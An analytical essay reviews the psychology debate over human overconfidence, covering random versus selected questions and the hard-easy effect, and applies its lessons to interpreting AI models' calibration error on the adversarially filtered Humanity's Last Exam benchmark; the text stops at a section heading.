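Hertwig and Ortmann give an example with the 20 largest cities in Australia. A person who knows only that Canberra is the capital can use this cue to guess that Canberra is the larger city in the 19 of 190 possible pairs that include it. The cue's validity is 0.74, because Canberra is larger than 14 of the other 19 cities. If an experimenter asks only about Canberra against Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide, the person states about 74% confidence each time and is wrong all five times. This is the extreme case of selecting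 on failure, because the cue always gives the same answer for the same pair, so the experimenter can find the failures in an almanac without testing anyone.

Experimenters could fill a set with tricky questions without meaning to. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, give two reasons why this happens: question writers want to test people's knowledge, and surprising facts come to mind more easily. For example, a quiz writer might well ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone wrongly chooses New York, but is unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome, where the obvious answer is right. Gigerenzer and colleagues found no earlier study of confidence in knowledge that had drawn its questions at random from a defined population.

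Vision researchers are used to this distinction. *Visions of rationality* (Chase et al., 1998) points out that they don't take the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, as evidence that people are generally bad at judging length.

### The German cities experiments

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the theory on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in every pair, which made 300 questions. They left no question out for being too easy or too hard. The same students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment used 97 new students, the same kind of general-knowledge set and a new random sample of 21 cities.

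| Experiment | Questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 general-knowledge questions (selected) | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| 1 | 300 city pairs (representative) | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| 2 | 50 general-knowledge questions (selected) | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 points |
| 2 | 210 city pairs (representative) | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 points |

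In the first experiment, the students' accuracy was 19 points lower on the general-knowledge questions than on the city questions, but their confidence was only four points lower. When they were 100% confident, they were right 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 90.8% on the city questions. The choice of questions mattered far more than the usual remedies for overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of the students that people tend to be overconfident, which made no difference to their confidence. They also offered half of the students a prize for the best performance, 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne. The prize raised confidence slightly and didn't improve accuracy.

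Random sampling removed the students' average overconfidence on the city questions, but their confidence in individual answers was still too extreme. They were underconfident when they stated low confidence and overconfident when they stated high confidence, and the two roughly cancelled out. Gigerenzer and colleagues report the number of answers and the accuracy at each confidence level for all 350 questions together, 300 of which were about cities. Taking the middle of each confidence range, we calculate an overconfidence score of about 1 point but an ECE of about 7.

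The two sets of questions also differed in subject, so perhaps people have a better idea of how much they know about cities. To check this, Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the share of students who had answered each general-knowledge question correctly, then picked 50 city questions with the same success rates. The students were overconfident again on these questions. The paper reports this result as a curve of accuracy against confidence, without a separate overconfidence score, and the curve is close to the one for the general-knowledge questions.

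The subject of the questions therefore wasn't the reason. However, the researchers chose the matched city questions by how often students had got them right, and this selection on outcomes can make even perfectly calibrated students look overconfident. The matched set is the closest thing in these experiments to an adversarially filtered benchmark. It shows that selection can create overconfidence in people who had almost none on average, but not whether the writers of the general-knowledge questions selected theirs the same way.

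The second experiment used a fresh draw of cities, which was a useful check because 300 questions about 25 cities aren't independent. Each city appears in 24 of them, so one city of surprising size could affect many answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues also told the new students explicitly that the percentage of correct answers at each confidence level should match that level. They let about half of the students use a scale from 0% to 100%, in case the usual floor of 50% had kept confidence artificially high. Neither change removed the overconfidence on the selected questions, which was 14.4 points with the full scale and 16.4 with the usual one.

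Overconfidence was about four fifths lower on the cities than on the selected questions, but it didn't quite disappear. Of the 97 students, 60 were overconfident on the cities and 37 were underconfident, whereas 92 were overconfident on the selected questions. If each student had been equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 37 would occur about one time in 40.

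Juslin and colleagues were developing similar ideas in Uppsala at the time. In a 1994 study, Juslin also found almost no average bias on randomly sampled questions, which people answered correctly roughly 70–80% of the time. Critics soon objected that the random samples were simply easier than the selected ones. Hoffrage and Hertwig later found that the result also depends on which cities are in the population being sampled.

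The selection theory predicts less overconfidence about future events, because experimenters can't pick questions for their surprising answers when the answers aren't known yet. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a 1987 study in which Ronis and Yates asked people to predict basketball games and answer general-knowledge questions. People got more of the general-knowledge questions right, yet they were more overconfident about those than about the games. This happened in all three groups, each of which stated confidence in a different way.

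The city results are also a problem for the idea that people talk themselves into their answers. If they do, they should do it with cities too, and sampling the questions at random shouldn't have reduced their overconfidence. Koriat and colleagues had tested this idea by asking people to write down a reason against their chosen answer before stating their confidence. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, this reduced overconfidence by only two points, and asking for one reason on each side reduced it by one point. Neither reduction was statistically significant, although writing a reason against the answer produced a small, significant improvement in calibration.

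Gigerenzer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that there is no need to assume a bias towards supporting evidence. An average near zero can also result from such a bias and an opposite error of about the same size, and the students' answers did contain errors in both directions. But the experiments do show that whatever bias people have isn't large enough to make them overconfident on every kind of question.

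### Estimating the total

After each block of 50 questions in the first experiment, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, the average estimate was only about one answer too low. On the city questions, the students thought they had got about 27 out of 50 right on average, but they had got about 36. Of the 80 students, 71 underestimated their total on the city questions. One of them estimated between 23 and 30 for each of the six blocks of city questions and scored between 32 and 40.

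The same students were therefore overconfident about single answers on the selected questions, but nearly accurate about how many they got right in total. On the randomly sampled questions, their confidence in single answers was accurate on average, and they greatly underestimated their total. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this difference between confidence in single answers and estimates of the total the confidence-frequency effect. They illustrate it with a wine expert who guesses where the grapes in a friend's bottles grew. He goes by the usual cues and is fairly confident in each guess, but he expects to get fewer right overall than that confidence would suggest because he knows his friend likes to choose untypical bottles. If the friend started choosing bottles at random without telling him, his confidence in each guess would match his results, and he would underestimate his total.

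According to the theory, asking people about one answer makes them think of German cities, while asking how many answers they got right makes them think of tests they have taken before. Tests usually include difficult and misleading questions, so people expect a low score.

The estimates fit this explanation, but they also suggest that the students paid little attention to the particular questions they were given. In the first experiment, their average estimates were about 51% correct on the general-knowledge questions and 53% on the city questions, although their true scores were 19 points apart. They may have been accurate on the general-knowledge questions mainly because these were a typical test and about half is a typical score. In the second experiment, students who judged 50 answers at a time did notice some of the difference, estimating 52.0% for the general-knowledge questions and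 63.5% for the city questions.

The students could also distinguish their confidence in single answers from their estimates of how many were right when they considered the two together. At the end of the first experiment, they estimated what share of their answers at each confidence level had been right. For answers they had given with 91–99% confidence, they estimated 83%, and the true figure was 82%. In interviews after the second experiment, most of the students asked about their 100% answers said they had been certain of each one. They also knew that a few would turn out to be wrong, but they couldn't tell which.

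The second experiment tested whether people simply use the two scales differently, so that 70% confidence in an answer and an estimate of 55% correct express the same belief. It varied how many answers the students judged at a time, from 50 down to two. On the selected questions, average confidence exceeded the estimated share correct by 18.9 points for blocks of 50 but only 6.9 points for blocks of two. On the cities, the gap fell from 15.7 points to 3.3. A fixed difference between the scales wouldn't shrink like this. The gap probably shrank because people who have just answered two questions remember how confident they were and base their estimate on that.

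Gigerenzer and colleagues also question whether overconfidence is an error at all. On a strict frequentist view, a probability describes how often something happens over a long series of cases and has no meaning for a single case. Someone who states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 75 right has therefore not broken any rule of probability. This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the finding that people are well calibrated on the cities depends on the same comparison between confidence and frequency. The argument is also weaker for the second experiment, in which the researchers told the students to match their confidence to the frequency of correct answers.

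### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, accepts that random sampling greatly reduces or removes overconfidence, but argues that it can also make people look better than they are at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUROC measures this ability, which is separate from calibration. In Koriat's example, a person answers 60% of the questions correctly, and states 90% confidence in every right answer and 89% in every wrong one. That person is overconfident by about 30 points, but their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

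Most studies find that people are more confident when they are right. Koriat suspected that this was partly because people answer most questions in those studies correctly. In 16 experiments with two-option questions on several topics, he separated the questions that most people got right from those that most people got wrong. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy on the first group and with lower accuracy on the second. When he used questions spread evenly from those that nobody got right to those that everybody did, confidence was highest at the two ends and lowest in the middle.

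Shared cues could produce this pattern. If nearly everyone relies on the same strong cue, nearly everyone gives the same answer with high confidence, whether or not the cue is right. On a random sample of questions about a familiar subject, such cues are usually right, so confidence is a useful guide to accuracy. If a benchmark builder keeps only the questions that most people get wrong, the cues fail on the questions that remain. People would then look overconfident, and they would tend to be most confident on the questions they most often got wrong. A random sample would show little of this because it would contain few such questions.

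## Was it the sampling, or were the sampled questions just easier?

In the first German cities experiment, the students got 72% of the randomly sampled questions right but only 53% of the selected ones, so the two sets differed in difficulty as well as in how the researchers had chosen them. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had reported that people were overconfident on sets of general-knowledge questions when they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. Random sampling may therefore have removed overconfidence in the cities experiment only because it produced easier questions.

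### The case for difficulty

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made this objection in 1992, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They also looked for hard random samples and, according to Juslin and colleagues, asked people to compare US states on population, voting rate and level of education. People got 68% of the population questions right, 51% of the voting questions and 49% of the education questions, and their confidence was higher than their accuracy. Griffin and Tversky concluded that they had refuted the theory behind the city experiments.

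They had their own explanation, which Tversky (1990) summarised in *Decision Under Conflict*. Evidence has strength, meaning how extreme it is, and weight, meaning how far it can be trusted. A warm letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer isn't credible. Tversky argued that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight, so they are overconfident when the evidence is strong but unreliable, and underconfident when it is reliable but not extreme. In one study, people predicted how they and someone they had just met would behave in a series of games where each player could cooperate or not. They were overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves.

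The same report describes predictions that no experimenter could have chosen for their surprising answers. Twenty students predicted the winners of 14 football games a week for five weeks and stated their confidence in each prediction. They could then bet on the prediction or on a lottery with a chance of winning equal to that confidence. Bets on the predictions won 64% of the time and bets on the lotteries 73%, so the students were overconfident by about nine points. In another study, 100 people at the 1988 Republican convention predicted how 13 states would vote in the presidential election. Bets on their predictions won 78% of the time and bets on the lotteries 80%. Tricky questions can't easily explain the football result, and the hard-easy effect predicts the smaller gap on the easier task.

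Other psychologists took Griffin and Tversky's side. Juslin and colleagues list several studies that found overconfidence on difficult questions, including Brenner and colleagues (1996) and Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997). Kahneman and Tversky repeated the argument about difficulty in 1996. Keren wrote in a 1997 review that enough studies had found overconfidence on carefully randomised questions.

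The voting and education questions are weaker evidence than they look, however. The confidence scale started at 50% and people were right about half the time, so their overconfidence score could hardly have been negative. At best, they could have recognised that they were guessing and scored about zero. A test on which people get every answer right would be just as one-sided, because they could only be calibrated or underconfident. Juslin and colleagues point out that one could "demonstrate" a general underconfidence bias by using such tests.

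### Comparing sets of equal difficulty

To separate sampling from difficulty, Juslin and colleagues collected results from studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the original researchers reported defining a population, such as all the countries in the world, and sampling from it at random. They counted the rest as selected. This gave them 95 selected and 35 representative sets, each answered by different people.

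| | Selected sets | Representative sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 points | 3 points |
| Overconfidence score on hard sets, matched at 65% correct | 10 points | 5 points |

Mean confidence was the same in both groups, so the whole difference in overconfidence came from accuracy, as the cue theory behind the city experiments predicts. The average size of the error was also small, so the scores near zero didn't come from large errors cancelling out between studies.

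The last row of the table addresses Griffin and Tversky's objection. Juslin and colleagues took the twelve representative sets with accuracy below 70% and matched each one with every selected set that had the same accuracy to two decimal places, 29 in all. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the representative ones, each with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. Accuracy was 65% in both groups, so difficulty can't explain the difference. But the hard sets still showed some overconfidence even when their questions were randomly sampled.

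The matching probably understates the effect of sampling. Representative sets with less than 70% correct are harder than most representative sets, and some will have scored that low because, by chance, they contained more misleading questions than the population they came from. Those extra misleading questions lower accuracy and raise the overconfidence score. The matched selected sets were close to the average for selected sets, so chance inflated their overconfidence scores less.

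But this was a comparison of existing studies, not an experiment. The selected and representative sets differed in topic, and about half of the representative sets came from the reviewers' own laboratory in Uppsala. Juslin and colleagues checked whether nationality explained the result, since Swedish participants were more common in the representative group, and found the same difference within the Swedish studies and within the others.

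Difficulty alone also fails to explain the 1987 basketball study, in which people were more overconfident on the easier of the two tasks.

### Three ways to get a hard-easy effect without a bias

Juslin and colleagues then asked whether the hard-easy effect was evidence of a bias. They measured the effect as the slope of a line relating overconfidence to accuracy across sets of questions. The slope was −0.72 for the selected sets and −0.53 for the representative ones. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a slope of zero would mean that confidence rose as fast as accuracy, while a slope of −0.72 means that it rose by only 0.28 points for each extra point of accuracy. They described three statistical effects that make the slope negative even if people's judgments are sound.

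Errors in reporting confidence can make people look overconfident on very hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones when the scale runs only from 50% to 100%. Suppose people know how likely they are to be right, but half of their reports are ten points too high and the other half ten points too low, and reports that would leave the scale stop at its end. People who are guessing then report 55% on average but are right 50% of the time, so a very hard set shows five points of overconfidence. People who are certain report 95% on average but are always right, so a very easy set shows five points of underconfidence.

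Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy enters both sides when the two are compared. If a set happens to contain a few extra questions that mislead people, its accuracy falls and its overconfidence score rises by the same amount. Juslin and colleagues give an example with four groups of people whose true accuracy and confidence are both 75%. By chance, two groups get 80% right and two get 70% right. The first two look five points underconfident and the others five points overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1, though nobody has a bias.

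Regression to the mean tends to make people look overconfident on the topics where they are least accurate and underconfident on the topics where they are most accurate. This happens because confidence and accuracy are only partly correlated across topics, so the topics with the lowest accuracy usually don't have the lowest confidence. Some of the effect is measurement error, but some would recur if researchers repeated the study, because people know less about certain topics than their cues suggest. Juslin and colleagues accept that the recurring part is a more genuine effect. They doubt that it shows a bias towards supporting evidence, because such a bias would have to reverse once people got more than about 75% right.

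Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 representative sets from their own laboratory for the first two effects. To account for the ends of the scale, they fitted a model of reporting errors to almost 40,000 answers. In this model, reports scatter around people's true confidence with a standard deviation of about 14 points, and that scatter alone would produce a slope of −0.22. To stop accuracy from entering the comparison twice, they used a method Klayman, Soll and colleagues published in 1999. They split each set into two halves, measured accuracy on one half and overconfidence on the other, and then swapped the halves, so that a run of bad luck in one half couldn't affect both measurements.

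| Representative sets from Uppsala | Slope | Variation in overconfidence explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | −0.63 | 51% |
| Corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 | 31% |
| Corrected for accuracy entering twice | −0.42 | 23% |
| Corrected for both | −0.20 | 6% |

After both corrections, the line predicts three points of overconfidence on a set where people get half the questions right and six points of underconfidence on a set where they get every question right. Klayman and colleagues had found something similar with questions on eight topics. After they split their data, the hard-easy effect was no longer statistically significant.

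Juslin and colleagues conclude that the remaining effect is modest, but their data don't rule out a larger one. The 95% interval for the final slope runs from −0.47 to 0.07, which includes both zero and a value close to the uncorrected slope for all the representative sets. The correction for reporting errors could also remove some real bias, because the model assumes that people's underlying judgments are calibrated and so counts any distortion of the right shape as a reporting error. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* says that estimates of this kind probably include systematic biases as well as random error. In 1997, Budescu and colleagues looked at how much people's reports varied, and their results suggest that reporting errors are too small to explain the miscalibration.

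Juslin and colleagues also ran a check that needs no model, plotting overconfidence against mean confidence instead of accuracy. Chance affects mean confidence much less than it affects accuracy, so overconfidence shares less error with it. The slope was no longer reliably different from zero for either kind of set. Overconfidence was around zero for the representative sets at every level of confidence, and around a higher level for the selected sets. In this comparison, how the questions were chosen still mattered, but there was no clear sign of a hard-easy effect.

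### Why even a perfect judge shows the effect

Merkle proves that the hard-easy effect will appear under almost any realistic conditions. Suppose a judge takes a series of tests. Let d be the share of answers that are right on a test and f the judge's mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is f − d. There is a hard-easy effect if d and f − d have a negative covariance across tests. This covariance is

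cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The covariance of d and f can't be larger than the product of their standard deviations, so if confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, the right-hand side must be negative. In the review by Juslin and colleagues, the standard deviation across sets was 4 points for mean confidence and 7 or 8 points for accuracy, so the slope had to be negative.

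Now suppose the judge is calibrated on every item, meaning that on any item where its confidence is t, its probability of being right is t.

1. On any one test, luck makes the share of right answers differ from the mean confidence. Call the difference ε, so that d = f + ε.
2. The overconfidence score is f − d, which equals −ε.
3. The judge is calibrated on every item, so ε averages zero whatever the value of f, and the two have no covariance.
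4. The covariance of accuracy and overconfidence is therefore cov(f + ε, −ε) = −var(ε).
5. If a test has K independent items, var(ε) is the average of t(1 − t) divided by K. This is positive unless the judge is completely certain about every item.

The covariance is therefore negative, and the perfect judge shows a hard-easy effect. Bad luck on a test lowers the judge's accuracy and raises its overconfidence score, so the test looks harder and the judge looks more overconfident.

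Suppose the judge's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The average of t(1 − t) is then 0.167. On a test of 50 questions, ε has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and on about one test in six the judge will look overconfident by at least that much. If all the tests are random draws from the same pool, the slope will be about −0.89, which is steeper than any slope Juslin and colleagues found. If the tests differ in difficulty, so that the judge's mean confidence varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope shrinks to −0.25.

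The other extreme is a judge whose confidence is unrelated to the questions, such as Merkle's example of a student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. For this judge, the covariance of d and f is zero and the slope is exactly −1. People between these extremes also show the effect. If a judge is calibrated but reports confidence with random error, Merkle's condition guarantees the effect as long as the variance of the errors is below the average of t(1 − t). In the example above, the condition would fail only if the errors had a standard deviation of more than 41 points, and published estimates are between about 12 and 17 points.

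Merkle concludes that we can't learn anything from the effect about how people form their confidence, because good and bad judges all show it. That is true of the effect's presence, but its size can still be informative. On long tests of clearly different difficulty, luck would give a calibrated judge a slope close to zero, while the careless student would still have a slope of −1. Luck therefore doesn't explain a steep slope on such tests.

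The proof also holds when the judge is an AI model. But AI benchmarks are often much longer than the tests psychologists used. With 2,500 independent items, the standard deviation of ε is at most one percentage point. Luck in the draw of questions can't make a calibrated model look very overconfident on a benchmark that long, but filtering out the items it gets right can, whatever the benchmark's length.

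### Would a rational person look overconfident?

Kahneman and Tversky held that people's probability judgments should be calibrated, and described their disagreement with Gigerenzer as one about norms. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, questions the calibration norm. He is concerned with overconfidence in the sense of being more confident than the evidence justifies, but a calibration study measures only whether people were right as often as they expected.

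Rational confidence can still be miscalibrated. Suppose an urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, and someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, it is rational to be 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But the tosses will land either all heads or all tails, so this person is certain to be miscalibrated. The number of questions can also be misleading, because ten questions whose answers must be all right or all wrong provide no more evidence about someone's calibration than one.

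An earlier draft, Dorst's *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020), makes the same point about filtering. If someone removes all the true claims from a test, a rational person will look overconfident on the rest, even though their confidence is as reasonable as before.

Dorst thinks a milder effect occurs whenever a test turns out to be hard. He imagines someone who can read a coin's bias from its markings, so her confidence that it will land heads is always correct. In his simulations, the biases are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Her mean confidence is 75% on tests where 75% of the coins land heads, 72.7% where only 60% do, and 77% where 90% do. Her confidence varies less than her score because a low score is due partly to weaker biases, which she can see and allow for, and partly to bad luck, which she can't foresee. Merkle's proof explains the same pattern algebraically.

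This suggests that researchers should compare real people with how a rational person would score on a test that turned out equally hard, rather than with perfect calibration. Dorst tried this with 200 US residents, one of whom he excluded for failing an attention check. Each answered 20 questions about which of two cities had more people, with the pairs drawn at random from all possible pairs of the 20 largest US cities.

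| Questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0% | 79.8% | 11.8 points |
| Hard (fewer than 75% of answers correct) | 45.2% | 75.1% | 29.9 points |
| Easy (more than 75% of answers correct) | 92.1% | 84.7% | −7.4 points |

Some of the difference between the hard and easy questions arises because Dorst sorted them by how often people had got them right. Selecting on outcomes creates a hard-easy effect even for a perfect judge. But people departed from calibration much further than his perfect judge did. To match their results, he had to assume that their stated confidence scattered around the rational level with a standard deviation of 30 points, which he accepts is a large departure from rationality in individual cases.

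Even this version rarely produced accuracy as low as people's on the hard questions. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had an accuracy of 51.5% or less, and the real figure was 45.2%. One difference is that the simulated coins land independently, while people tend to make the same errors on the same question. Many people think Denver is larger than Phoenix or Seattle larger than San Jose, and a question that misleads one of them will probably mislead others. Dorst therefore tried another model in which the evidence is more misleading on some occasions than on others. It fitted well with less random error, about 15 points. However, he thought of using it only after seeing the data, and he says readers should be very cautious about the comparison.

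His experiment therefore supports the claim that rational people would show some hard-easy effect. It is much weaker evidence that the people he tested were rational, because a model flexible enough to represent their evidence as misleading can represent a lot of overconfidence as rational.

### What the dispute settled

People were less overconfident on randomly sampled questions than on selected ones, and difficulty doesn't fully explain why, because the difference remained when accuracy was equal. Overconfidence on a hard test also isn't enough to show a bias, since a perfectly calibrated judge would look overconfident on the tests where they happened to score badly. Both sides had assumed that a theory of confidence should explain the hard-easy effect, but Merkle's proof removed much of the reason to assume this.

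The evidence doesn't settle whether people have a small general tendency towards overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues argue that clear evidence of this tendency would have to include overconfidence on easy questions, where the statistical effects push towards underconfidence. They found no study in which people answered more than 75% of representative questions correctly and still showed statistically significant overconfidence. This test is demanding because the statistical effects could hide a bias of a few points. The second German cities experiment came close to meeting it, with 75.3% correct and 2.8 points of overconfidence.

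The results also depend on how researchers ask for confidence. Instead of offering two answers, they can ask for a range that is 90% likely to contain, say, the length of the Amazon. Dorst notes that such ranges often miss the true value as much as half the time. Klayman and colleagues and a 1999 study by Juslin's group both found more overconfidence with ranges than with two-option questions. Juslin's group, which did the most to explain overconfidence away, attributed most of the difference to random errors in judgment, which affect ranges differently, but also found a modest bias towards staying too close to one's first guess.

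Dorst suggests that rational people might miss this often too. Someone who gives a 90% range with equal chances of missing on either side is 95% confident in each end. If only 75% of judgments held with that confidence are true on a hard test, each end fails a quarter of the time. Both ends can't fail at once, so the range misses half the time. This arithmetic works for a single test that turns out to be hard, but it doesn't explain why ranges are too narrow on test after test, because bad luck should average out.

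Researchers who sample questions at random must also choose which population to sample from. German students were almost perfectly calibrated on average about cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, while Dorst's participants were overconfident by 12 points about the 20 largest cities in the United States. Both sets of questions were drawn at random. The people, countries and decades also differed, so the choice of cities may not fully explain the gap, but neither result can be generalized to people's confidence about all cities.

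## What does a high calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam show?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI first released in January 2025. About two fifths of the questions are in mathematics, and the rest range from chemistry to Biblical Hebrew. When the exam came out, the leading models got fewer than 10% of the questions right but were usually about 90% confident in their answers. The builders took this as a sign that the models were making things up, but they had also picked the questions because leading models failed them.

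### How the builders chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics and others with graduate degrees, contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam and competed for $500,000 in prizes (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, *Nature*, 2026).

1. The builders' website ran each draft question past several models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview.
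2. A question with a short exact answer passed if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors improve their questions, which left about 6,000 candidates.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private, to check later whether models had merely learned the public ones.

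The attempts probably include several versions of the same question. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the builders encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options. HLE therefore combines a filter with the kind of live adversarial writing used in Adversarial NLI.

| Model | Used for screening | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
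| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 |

The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the low accuracies are "partially by design". It attributes the screening models' few correct answers to randomness in their output, and warns that small gains near zero aren't strong evidence of progress. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, so guessing on those and leaving the rest blank would score up to 4.8% on average. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that.

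The screening did not use DeepSeek R1 or Claude 4 Sonnet, yet both did about as badly as o1. We would expect this if models of similar strength fail many of the same questions.

### From calibration error to hallucination

The paper makes no similar allowance for calibration. It argues that the models should recognise their uncertainty because they do so badly on HLE, but that they fail to notice when a question is beyond them. The builders' earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), went further and described high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page still calls the original results "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination in all measured models".

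*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, and gives two extreme cases. A model that invents every answer and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right and also states 0% confidence has an error of 100, though it never hallucinates.

These cases show that the measure can fail, but neither resembles GPT-4o's results, which combined very low accuracy with high confidence. Anyone who believed its stated confidence on these 2,500 questions would have been badly misled. It is harder to tell whether its confidence would also be misleading on questions that nobody had picked for being too difficult for it.

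Two details of the scoring also raise the reported calibration error. If a response doesn't state a confidence level, the grading model records it as 100%. And when the answer key is wrong, a correct answer given with high confidence is scored as a confident mistake.

### What would a model that always states 90% score?

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. Its RMS calibration error is then about 90 minus its accuracy, so the error is 87 at 3% accuracy and 40 at 50% accuracy. The error falls because the model answers many more questions correctly, even though it is no better at judging which of its answers are right.

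The same arithmetic works in reverse. For an overconfident model, accuracy plus calibration error gives the constant confidence that would have produced the same error. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, published the mean stated confidence of four models on HLE, which makes it possible to check this shortcut. For o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and o1, the sums are 54, 75, 93 and 91, and the actual means were 55, 77, 96 and 93. (An RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so some of the published figures must be off by a point or two.)

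The next table gives the sums for a wider range of models. The last two rows show the top two models on Scale Labs' leaderboard in late November 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview come from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, which took them from the leaderboard in May.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
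| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94 |

Between GPT-4o and the leader in November 2026, the calibration error fell by 50 points, and the 52-point rise in accuracy is enough to explain the whole fall. Accuracy and calibration error add up to 80 or more for 38 of the 53 models for which Scale Labs lists an error.

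The leaders' calibration has arguably got worse since August 2025, when the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had GPT-5's figures of 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. The top entry's accuracy has since risen by 29 points, but its error has fallen by only 11. If the new leader's accuracy and error added up to 75, as GPT-5's did, its error would be about 20.

### Models with the same accuracy

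The sum of accuracy and calibration error also varies widely between models, so they can't all be stating 90% confidence on every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-placed model both answered about 46.5% of the questions correctly, but Gemini's error was 51 and the other model's was 20. Gemini's error is close to the 54 it would have got by stating 100% every time. Similarly, in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 72 and o3 had an error of 34, although their accuracies were within two points of each other.

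A low score on filtered questions therefore doesn't automatically produce a high calibration error, since some models state much lower confidence than others on the same questions. But lower confidence overall doesn't mean that a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that stated 67% confidence for every answer, right or wrong, would get about the same error as the second-placed model.

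Han and colleagues examined o3, whose calibration error was much lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Its stated confidence was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%. Replacing each confidence with a random number gave an error of 36, which was not significantly different from o3's own 34. Within o3's answers, higher confidence didn't visibly go with higher accuracy. For o1, random numbers would have lowered the error from 83 to 45.

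They also ran the models on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems that these models nearly always solve.

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence | HLE error | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k confidence | GSM8k error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |

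o3 was the best-calibrated model on HLE but the worst on GSM8k. Much of its advantage on HLE seems to come from being less confident in general, which lowers calibration error on HLE, where most answers are wrong, but raises it on GSM8k, where nearly all are right. HLE can mainly reveal overconfidence and GSM8k mainly underconfidence, as with the very hard and very easy tests in the dispute over human overconfidence. Han and colleagues suggest trying questions of intermediate difficulty.

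The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's calibration error on GSM8k fell from 24 to 9, even though o3 didn't give an explanation.

### How much of the error could come from the screening?

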